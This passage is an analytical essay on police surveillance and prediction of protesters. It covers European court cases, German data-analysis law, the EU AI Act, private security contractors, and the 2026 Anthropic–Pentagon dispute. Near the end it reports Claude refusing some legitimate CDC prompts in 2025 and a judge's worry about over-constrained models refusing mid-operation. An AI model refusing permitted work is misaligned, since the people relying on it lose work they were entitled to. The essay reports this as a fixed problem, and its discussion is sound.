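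The UK Supreme Court nevertheless sided with the police in 2015, by four votes to one. Lord Sumption considered the intrusion minor because Catt had protested in public. He accepted that police needed such records to assess threats to public order, to find suspects and witnesses, and to study groups persistently associated with violence. He also pointed out that police can judge the value of most intelligence only in hindsight. An officer taking names at a violent protest does not know which names will matter.

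The Strasbourg judges thought police were entitled to collect Catt's details, because he had repeatedly and publicly aligned himself with a violent group. But they ruled unanimously that police had no good reason to keep them. British rules set a minimum of six years before a review but no maximum, and the judges saw no sign that anyone had meaningfully reviewed Catt's entries. Police had already concluded that he was not a danger. The judges also said that the entries revealed his political opinions, which deserve extra protection, and that keeping the entries "must have had a 'chilling effect'".

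The government argued that finding and deleting every mention of Catt would be too much work. The judges replied that police had deleted many other records in 2012, and that a government could not build a database that was hard to edit and then use that difficulty as an excuse not to delete records.

The ruling did not forbid the database. Two of the seven judges wanted to go further and find the law itself too vague, because it let police store information for "policing purposes". A rule that police may keep only the information they need does little to limit them if the purpose is undefined. This criticism would have helped other activists more than the majority's reasoning, which depended heavily on Catt's circumstances, including his age. In *European Court finds UK Government in violation of John Catt's privacy rights* (2019), a statement from his solicitors, Bhatt Murphy, Catt said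 he expected police to destroy their data on other peaceful protesters too, although the court had not ordered this.

The case also showed how much a right to deletion depends on police searching their records honestly. During the British proceedings, police appeared to have only two reports left that mentioned Catt. They later found four more and could not explain why they had missed them.

### A cardboard figure on the Moscow metro

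On August 23, 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, a messaging service. Nothing in the pictures identified Glukhin, but police had his name and address within two days of finding them. They arrested him at a metro station a week after the journey. He said they told him that face-recognition cameras had identified him.

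A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. Lone protesters in Russia do not normally have to notify the authorities, but they do if they use a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the cardboard figure was one.

In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Russian government told the European Court of Human Rights that the police had acted lawfully, but did not answer when the judges asked whether the police had used face recognition. Russian law did not require police to record its use. The judges inferred that the police had used it, because they had identified Glukhin so quickly and nobody offered another explanation. The inference was reasonable, since the government could have settled the question by denying it.

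The judges called face recognition "particularly intrusive" and said that its live use needed the strongest justification. Russia had very little justification, since Glukhin had not blocked traffic, damaged anything or endangered anyone. Russian law also let police process people's faces in connection with any court case, however minor. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800.

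The court did not decide whether police may use face recognition in general, and it accepted that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends on modern techniques. A police force looking for someone who had stabbed a marcher would therefore have a much better case for using it. The ruling came too late to restrain Moscow's police, because Russia had stopped being a party to the Convention in September 2022.

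### Stopped on the way to a protest

By then, Moscow's police were also using the cameras to stop people before they could protest. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* dates this practice to the months after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but it may have begun earlier. Reuters' *Face control* described a photo blogger whom police stopped in the metro on his way to a rally in January 2021.

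In May 2022 Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, was going to an anti-war protest when officers stopped him at a metro station and said he was on a wanted list. About a week earlier he had stood alone in a Moscow square with a poster reading "Peace to Ukraine". Police released him after a few hours, then detained him again on his way home. They stopped him in the metro three more times that year.

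OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, counted at least 141 people whom police detained preventively in 2022, often on public holidays when the authorities expected protests. Reuters interviewed 29 people stopped in the metro, and all but one understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them. Police held them for ten minutes to 18 hours and charged none of them. At least 12 signed a document before their release, promising not to protest or acknowledging a warning.

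The cameras only identified who had entered the station. The prediction was in the list of people to stop, which seems to have been based on the assumption that anyone who had protested before might do so again. A police source told a Russian news agency that officers used a database of regular protesters, according to IAPP's *Inside Russia's use of facial recognition tech to monitor protestors*. The assumption was right about Chernyshov in May, but apparently wrong about a man going to the theatre with his family and a woman taking her mother to the doctor. A journalist named Ivanov told the press-freedom group IPI that he had not been to any recent protest. The system had matched his face to a picture from a news post about his release after police detained him for covering a demonstration.

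The list predicted only that the people on it would protest. As in Xinjiang, nobody can calculate how often it was right, because police acted first.

### Why linking old records is a new intrusion

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham program and named its version hessenDATA. It connected three police databases, including one that covered every case police handled. It also drew on data from seized phones and on radio-cell queries, which list the phones near a mast at a given time. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) records that 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA and that police used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

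Hesse bought the software because police had failed to connect information about the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group that carried out a series of murders across Germany. The state argued that useful warnings were going unnoticed in separate systems.

Suppose Helen lives in Hesse and once reported a stolen bicycle. Her phone appears in a radio-cell query because someone burned a car near a march she attended, and her number is in a phone that police seized from a friend. Each record has an innocent explanation, and police obtained each one lawfully. Linked together, they place her near a crime and connect her to a suspect, which no officer knew before. The court treated automated analysis as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification because software can produce new information about a person and, in the court's view, come close to a full profile.

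The Federal Constitutional Court did not reject automated data analysis in principle, and it accepted that the software could reveal threats that officers would otherwise miss. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the court's English summary of the ruling, explains that the more an analysis can reveal, the stronger the reasons police need to use it.

| What the law lets the analysis do | What police need before using it |
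|---|---|
| Reveal a great deal about people | An identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty |
| Reveal less, because the law limits the data and methods | An identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or weaker grounds if life or liberty is at stake |
| Reveal only what officers could realistically find by hand, or only mark dangerous places | Possibly no more than respect for the purpose for which police collected the data |

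An "identifiable danger" requires facts that point to a particular threat, not just a general hope of preventing crime. The lightest rule could cover place-based prediction, as long as it produces no information about individuals.

Hesse's law and a similar one in Hamburg, which police there had not yet used, failed this test. Both allowed analysis to prevent serious crimes without requiring an identifiable danger, and neither set real limits on the data or methods. Their wording would also have allowed police to forecast how dangerous a person was, which the court called "predictive policing". Hesse said that its officers always started from a suspected past crime and then judged whether similar ones would follow. The court replied that this practice still did not require an identifiable danger, and that it had to judge what the law allowed, not just what the police currently did.

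The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. About 12,000 of the 14,000 cases in which Hesse's police used the platform each year relied on the power that the court found unconstitutional. The court left in place the separate power to avert specific dangers.

### German law and Palantir in late 2026

Other states went ahead with their own laws. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for a new police analysis system that would take the judgment into account (Euro Security, *Herrmann*, 2023). Brüning's *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (2026) reports that police in several states were using Gotham by 2026.

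The federal government wants to give the same kind of power to its two police forces, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. It also wants to let investigators use automated analysis and biometric searches in criminal cases. Parliament first debated the plans in July 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei*, 2026). By then, more than 167,000 people had signed a petition against them (Baack, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*, 2026). Legal scholars were still discussing the plans as drafts in September.

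On September 25, both chambers approved a separate law on the Federal Police, after a botched vote in July, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The powers it grants include live face recognition, checks without a specific suspicion and the use of AI, according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026).

Critics say that the drafts on data analysis neglect the guidance the court gave lawmakers in 2023. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the simplest remedy, restricting the input data. Brüning objects that investigators would not need a judge's approval. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, finds no adequate answers on discrimination, human control or how people could challenge a result.

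Botta (2026) goes further in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, arguing that pooling police data is unconstitutional even before anyone runs a search. Police combine data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders in one permanent pool, and Botta objects that the laws set no time limits and no threshold for adding someone. The argument resembles the reasoning in Catt's case. It would protect activists better than a rule about searches alone, since people in the pool cannot know when the next search will include them.

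### The EU ban, word by word

Since February 2025 the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned some person-based prediction. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling that person or assessing their "personality traits and characteristics".

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their behaviour, interests or movements. The act's preamble gives nationality, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics. Because the ban includes the word "solely", a system that also takes other things into account may escape it. The article also exempts AI that helps a human assess whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

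The EU ban does not cover hot-spot maps, because they forecast crime in a street and do not assess any individual. The European Commission takes the same view in its guidelines of February 2025, but warns that the ban can apply once police use a person's address to score that person.

The ban applies most clearly to a score that predicts violence from a protester's posts, because the posts are personal data and the software uses them to evaluate their author. If the protester had posted a plan to burn down a bank, however, police could use AI to help them examine it, because the plan would be a fact linked to a crime.

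If the vendor adds Helen's arrest at the sit-in to the score, it can argue that the score no longer rests solely on profiling, because an arrest is a verifiable fact. The act gives this argument some support, since it lists tools that assess "past criminal behaviour" as high-risk rather than forbidden. But the arrest is also one more piece of personal data in Helen's profile. It shows that police once suspected her of trespass, which is not directly linked to any violence she might commit next year. The guidelines require additional elements to be real, substantial and meaningful, so that a token one can't be used to avoid the ban. On the better reading, the score is still illegal. However, the guidelines do not bind judges, and a long record of convictions for violence would be a much harder case than one dropped charge.

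The ban has other gaps that matter to activists. It covers only predictions of criminal offences, so police may still forecast that Helen will go to a lawful march, or that someone will commit an administrative offence like Glukhin's. It also applies only to AI, which the act distinguishes from software that follows rules written by people. A list that adds five points for each arrest could therefore remain legal, although it may be cruder than the systems the EU has banned.

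### National security and high-risk systems

The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. An intelligence service could therefore score activists in a way that would be illegal for the police. The act would apply if the police then used the same system for ordinary law enforcement. The exclusion matters because it is often intelligence agencies that watch political extremists. In November 2026, for example, Germany's parliament passed a reform meant to strengthen its domestic and foreign intelligence services (Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026)). The European Convention still applies to such agencies, so an activist could rely on Catt's case even where the AI Act does not apply.

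Many police tools that the ban does not cover count as high-risk and are therefore subject to duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Pfeffer (2026) argues in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that automated analysis platforms like those in Germany regularly belong in this category. These duties were set to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change the ban on crime prediction.

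### Britain's choice

Britain has left the EU, so the AI Act does not bind its police, and the government is investing in prediction. In August 2025 it announced plans for a map, due by 2030, that would combine police, council and social-services data to forecast where crime will happen. The Ministry of Justice's homicide prediction project, since renamed, concerns individuals rather than places.

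British oversight is mostly voluntary. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues explain in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) that central government departments have to publish records of the algorithms they use, but police forces don't have to. By 2025 only two police records had appeared. Under national guidance, forces should check whether a tool affects some groups more than others, but the guidance gives little detail on how to do this.

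In its February 2025 report *Automated Racism*, Amnesty International's British branch called for a ban on place-based as well as person-based predictive policing systems, because both learn from records that reflect discriminatory policing.

Jorgensen and colleagues found support for a narrower ban. They brought together 15 police officers, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day to rate 13 uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk. All four groups that returned a form on predicting individuals' offending rated it unacceptable. They objected to the idea itself, not just to the software's performance. All three groups that rated maps of crime hot spots chose medium risk, which meant police could use them only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks.

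Agreement between police officers and people who campaign about their conduct matters, but the sample does not represent either the police or the public. Most participants came through a programme to reduce racism in policing. Four of five groups gave the lowest risk rating to software that analyses community sentiment from public data. That should worry activists, because police could use similar software to find out who is angry with them. The workshop's focus on race may explain the low rating, and participants thinking about protest might have noticed this risk.

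### A ban or better safeguards?

Supporters of safeguards can cite the NSU case to argue that police may hold scattered evidence of a real plot, and that a ban that stopped them from connecting it could lead to deaths. They can also argue that vendors will work around the definitions in a ban, while a requirement to get a judge's approval applies whatever the software is called. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, wants both bans and safeguards, with clear red lines and systems that independent experts can check.

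Each safeguard solves a different problem. A warrant requires police to explain their suspicion to someone outside the force before they search. This works well when they have a suspect, but a judge cannot sensibly review each of a million scores. An audit can reveal that most flags are wrong if police record what happened to the people they flagged. Deletion rules stop an old arrest from raising a score forever, which also weakens the feedback loop.

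None of these makes a rare event easier to predict. Even an excellent tool for flagging violent protesters would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged, and an audit would only confirm this. Police who have enough evidence to persuade a judge that someone is planning an attack have little need for a score. This is the best argument for banning the prediction of violence by individual protesters, and it is stronger than the argument for banning maps, which forecast more common events.

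But a ban on prediction would not have helped Catt, whose problem was an old file, and Moscow's police could replace a score with a list of names. Jorgensen and colleagues note that critics of the AI Act also say its exceptions let police continue many of the practices it appears to restrict. Activists therefore need limits on police records even where the law forbids scores. A sensible minimum would be a fixed date for deleting files on people whom police do not suspect of a crime, and any extension would require a reason specific to that person.

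Police would also have to log every search and every use of face recognition, and let an outside body read the log. Glukhin could show that police had identified him suspiciously quickly, but someone whom police take a month to find would have much less evidence to give a court.

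## The companies that supply the tools

Rules about police files bind the police, but much of the software that holds those files comes from private companies. These companies do not have to answer records requests, and the American constitution mostly does not restrain them. When police buy a tool, the people who are supposed to check a decision about an activist may therefore be unable to check part of it.

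### Secret scores and purchased data

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing among other things his score on COMPAS, the risk tool for defendants. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the tool's maker treated the weighting of his answers as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, reasoning that he could check the answers and records behind the score, and that judges could consider a score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court also required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret.

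Checking the inputs would not help Helen much. She could confirm that police arrested her at the sit-in, but she could not find out that the arrest was worth five points or argue that it should be worth none.

PredPol's founders published their formula, and the software still became the most widely used of its kind in the United States. This weakens companies' argument that they need secrecy to stop rivals from copying their work. Secrecy also hinders individuals who want to challenge a result more than researchers who want to check a tool's accuracy. Pollanen could calculate how often COMPAS flags were wrong from the scores and arrest records, without knowing the weights.

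Police can also buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain someone's location history from a phone company. The ruling did not deal with data that is for sale, and many phone apps pass locations to brokers who sell them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that immigration agencies were using location data from a broker called Venntel. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when using such data.

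Data brokers also have information on protesters. BuzzFeed News reported that in June 2020 the broker Mobilewalla published estimates of the age, sex and race of people at Black Lives Matter protests in four cities, based on data from nearly 17,000 phones. Mobilewalla published only totals and made no predictions, but such location data can show where a phone is kept overnight, which often makes it possible to identify its owner.

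Officials can fairly ask why police should need a warrant for something any advertiser can buy. One answer is that the government, unlike an advertiser, can stop Helen at the border. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

### Pennsylvania's intelligence bulletins

In 2009 Pennsylvania's homeland security office hired the Institute of Terrorism Research and Response, a private firm, to warn it of threats to important infrastructure. The state awarded the contract, worth about $103,000 a year, without competitive bids. Several times a week the firm produced a bulletin that listed coming events and the groups behind them. The firm made these forecasts by hand, and much of what they covered was lawful politics, including public meetings about gas drilling, screenings of the anti-fracking documentary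 *Gasland* and a gay pride festival.

The office sent the bulletins to gas companies as well as police. This came out in September 2010, after Virginia Cody, a retired Air Force officer who opposed drilling, passed on a bulletin. The office's director, James Powers, mistakenly thought she supported the industry and emailed her that he wanted to support the gas companies "while not feeding those groups fomenting dissent".

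Governor Ed Rendell apologised, said he was embarrassed and let the contract lapse. Powers resigned within weeks. The head of the state police, Frank Pawlowski, told state senators that the bulletins were like the *National Enquirer*, a gossip tabloid that is occasionally right.

Police need to know when a crowd is coming, and giving them a calendar of public events is different from keeping files on individuals. The problem was that the bulletin listed these events as threats. The firm had a contract to report threats, and the state would have had little reason to renew it if the firm had found none. This gives a seller an incentive to count more people as threats, even if nobody acts in bad faith. A firm would lose its reputation if it missed a bomb, but it would normally lose nothing by listing a film screening, because the people at the screening would never find out.

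### TigerSwan at Standing Rock

In September 2016, the pipeline company Energy Transfer hired TigerSwan, a security firm founded by military veterans. Thousands of people had joined the Standing Rock Sioux in North Dakota to oppose the Dakota Access pipeline, which the tribe feared would pollute its water. Another contractor's guards had just used dogs against protesters, and some of the dogs had bitten people.

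In May 2017 The Intercept published leaked TigerSwan documents that described aerial photography, social media monitoring and efforts to place informants in the protest camps. TigerSwan wrote regular situation reports, tracked individual activists and shared intelligence with police. In one report, the company called the movement "an ideologically driven insurgency with a strong religious component" and compared it to jihadist fighters.

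Most of this work identified people and recorded what they did, but TigerSwan also based a forecast on its comparison of the protesters to jihadist fighters. When the camps closed in early 2017, it expected the protesters to spread out to other places, as fighters do after a war. Some did join other pipeline campaigns. That was easy to foresee without the comparison, since people who have camped through a Dakota winter to stop one pipeline will probably oppose the next, and it did not show that they would be violent.

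Energy Transfer had good reason to want protection. Two activists, Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, burned construction equipment and cut holes in the pipeline, mostly in Iowa, and publicly confessed in July 2017. But guarding valves and machinery would have addressed this danger more directly than reporting on prayer camps.

TigerSwan also had a commercial interest in having the movement seen as an insurgency rather than a local dispute about water, because an insurgency would call for a counterinsurgency firm. According to records that The Intercept described in 2023, the firm offered other oil companies the methods it had used at Standing Rock.

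Voters in Pennsylvania could blame a governor, but TigerSwan's client was a company, Energy Transfer, so protesters had no official to vote out and could not use records laws against either firm. The little accountability there was came from North Dakota's licensing board, which had refused TigerSwan a licence and sued it for working without one. TigerSwan said it had provided management consulting, which needed no licence. In 2020 it settled for $175,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The board had obtained about 16,000 documents during the dispute, and Energy Transfer fought to keep them from the public until the state's Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022.

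### Palantir and its customers

Palantir's software links records that police and other agencies hold in separate systems. The company defends itself in a blog post, *Palantir Is Not a Data Company*, by saying that it does not collect or sell personal data, and that its customers own their data and decide how to use it. Its product documents add that administrators can restrict who sees a record, and that the software logs what users do so that customers can trace abuse.

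In Hesse, police supplied the records and state law set the rules, which is why the constitutional court struck down part of the law and did not ban the software. In Los Angeles, the police department chose the criteria for the points system behind its list of "chronic offenders". Palantir's software helped analysts apply those criteria faster and compile dossiers on the people ranked. A 2019 review by the department's inspector general found that 44 per cent of the people on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

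A police force that owns its data can still find it hard to change suppliers. In 2017 the New York police decided to replace Palantir and asked for the analysis their officers had produced, in a form that another system could read. BuzzFeed News reported that the two sides were in dispute because Palantir regarded the means of translating the analysis as its own intellectual property. The police owned the records, but they had more trouble taking years of work on how the records were connected.

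ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, shows how an agency can come to depend on a supplier. Palantir had supplied its case-management system for about a decade when, in April 2025, ICE gave the company roughly $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a platform for choosing whom to deport and tracking who has left. ICE did not hold a competition because, it said, only Palantir could deliver the system in time, partly because the company already knew ICE's systems. That may well have been true, and the argument will be stronger at the next renewal because Palantir will know those systems even better.

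In 2020 Palantir told Amnesty International that it had deliberately declined work with ICE's deportation branch. This weakens the claim that how a tool is used is purely the customer's business, because a supplier that can turn down a use on principle has some responsibility for the uses it accepts.

The claim about logs is partly right. EFF could count protest-related searches of Flock's cameras only because the system had recorded each one, and the Maine plaintiffs could attribute a label to a particular agent. But EFF needed public-records requests to get this information, and the plaintiffs needed a federal lawsuit. Hesse's police used their platform in thousands of cases a year, far more than a supervisor can review. The reason an officer enters in the log may be just "investigation". The log also belongs to the agency using the system, which has no reason to look for abuse it approves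 of.

### The Falun Gong case against Cisco

People harmed by a government may try to sue its suppliers instead. Followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, brought the best-known such case in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had customised its technology to help China track them and knew that the police would use it for torture and other crimes, according to Partners in Justice (2026). The technology identified and tracked people but did not forecast their behaviour. Cisco's supporters, such as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), say that the company lawfully sold networking equipment.

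For years, the lawsuit centered on what a supplier must know or intend to be liable. Suppose a company sells police a tool for searching phone records and learns that they are using it to find and torture members of a banned church. Under a *knowledge* test, the company is liable if it keeps giving substantial help. Under a *purpose* test, it is liable only if it wants the persecution to succeed, so a company that cares only about the sale is not liable. A federal appeals court in California applied the knowledge test in 2023 and let the case proceed, although courts elsewhere in the country had required purpose.

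A leaked Cisco presentation from 2002 included a slide that listed combating Falun Gong among the goals of China's police network. Cisco said the slide quoted Chinese officials. If so, it is good evidence that someone at Cisco knew what the customer wanted, but not that Cisco shared the goal.

The US Supreme Court ended the case on June 23, 2026, without choosing between the tests. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law, and one of them had also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act. By six votes to three, the justices held that courts cannot create new grounds for lawsuits under the first law and that the second does not cover people who aid and abet torture, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains. A supplier's state of mind therefore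 no longer matters under these two laws, since even a company that hoped its customer would torture people could not be sued under them for helping.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion relied on the separation of powers, the idea that Congress should decide who can sue. *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, from the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, recounts Justice Sonia Sotomayor's reply in dissent that the majority had used that principle to overturn precedent and remove almost any meaningful chance of suing American companies and individuals for complicity in crimes such as torture. The majority is right that Congress could pass a law allowing such suits. But Congress has had since 2011 to notice the problem, and the people most affected live in China and can't vote in American elections.

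Other laws still apply, but American criminal law generally punishes someone who helps with a crime only if they intend it to succeed. In a terrorism case in 2023, the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable merely because the Islamic State used a service open to everyone. A supplier is therefore safest selling a general product and most exposed to liability when it tailors one to a customer's plan. A Chinese dissident would still need to find a law that allows them to make that argument.

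### What AI companies forbid

Suppliers can refuse in advance to allow such uses of their tools, even though courts seldom hold them responsible afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an unusually explicit *Usage Policy*. It forbids customers to track people without their consent, or to use the company's products for "predictive policing" or for suggesting whom police should investigate or arrest. It also forbids scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without their consent or notice. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* describes a report that law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by an earlier version of the policy.

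OpenAI forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", according to a copy of its rules kept by ConductAtlas. The wording closely follows the EU's ban, including the word "solely", so neither covers predictions that also use other information.

Microsoft bars American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported. In February 2025, by contrast, Google dropped a pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms.

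Companies can also change the rules for particular customers. Anthropic reserves the right to agree to different terms with some governments if it judges the safeguards adequate. Its terms for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A public fight over those two limits broke out in 2026.

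### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The two sides exchanged drafts for months, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on February 24 at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and then gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", a category meant for products that an adversary might sabotage, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

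In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused to provide the company's AI for mass domestic surveillance. He argued that some forms of such surveillance are legal only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can automatically assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale.

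The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was already illegal (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The department objected to a company having a veto over the armed forces. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

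Both sides could be right about the law if the department did not count buying records as surveillance. But then limiting Claude to "lawful" uses would not rule out what Anthropic was worried about. The dispute was about what a contract should allow, and nobody has shown that the department planned to use Claude to monitor or score activists.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Days later Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which disagreed.

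Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on August 27. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found that it had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The government had feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The undisputed evidence was that Anthropic could not alter a model, shut it down or see what people asked it once the department had it. Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract the day after Hegseth's formal designation, saying that "we are very close here".

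On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A refusal during a battle would be much more serious. Still, the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and could reject one that refuses too much without declaring its maker a security risk.

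Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

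### If a rival supplies the tool

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day of Trump's order, so the department seems to have lost nothing when Anthropic lost it as a customer. Similarly, when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to police departments in 2020, Clearview AI kept selling it to them. After the platforms cut off Geofeedia, its rivals also kept selling.

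But the replacement came with conditions too. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits "all lawful purposes", and critics soon called its protections vague. On March 2 the company announced new wording that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, with safety software that it runs itself. OpenAI says this lets it check that the department keeps to the limits, which Anthropic could not do.

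It is hard to say how much of this is due to Anthropic. OpenAI says it had the same limits in mind from the start. But the clause on purchased data came four days after Amodei's public refusal, in which he warned about the danger of such data. His refusal probably influenced the terms, even though it did not stop the sale.

OpenAI's amended clause may protect an activist better than the other company's. If an analyst compiled Helen's posts, her car's movements and her purchased location history, that would hardly be "mass" surveillance, but it would be deliberate monitoring of an American. But the clause covers only intentional surveillance and begins with "consistent with applicable laws", and OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's statements that week raised more questions than they answered. Neither company's terms with the department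 bind the FBI, ICE or the local police, which are more likely to be interested in Helen.

Refusing to supply a tool has more effect when few others can supply the same thing. American limits on advanced chips seem to have slowed Geedge's work on political risk because China had no equal substitute and the limits applied to every American seller at once. A single company can rarely have that effect, but it can cause a delay, as the department's six-month period for phasing out Claude suggests, and it can make a secret negotiation public.

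### Who should draw the line

The case for leaving the decision to governments is that voters can remove them, while nobody elected Amodei. A company willing to block surveillance could later block something the public wants. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on.

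This is a good argument against a supplier that could interfere with an operation, but a weaker one against a supplier that states its terms in advance and offers to leave if they are unacceptable, as Anthropic did. Allowing a government to punish such a company also discourages others from objecting. Lin's ruling protects criticism, but EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) points out that it does not settle whether a company's choice of permitted uses is protected speech.

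The government also consists of separate bodies. The department asked for every lawful use, but Congress decides what is lawful, and it has not settled whether agencies may buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, wants Congress to act so that Americans' privacy does not depend on contract talks between officials and a few executives. Companies should be free to refuse in the meantime, but a statute could bind every agency and supplier, require police to tell people affected by a purchased score how it works, and stay in force when a company changes its policy or chief executive.
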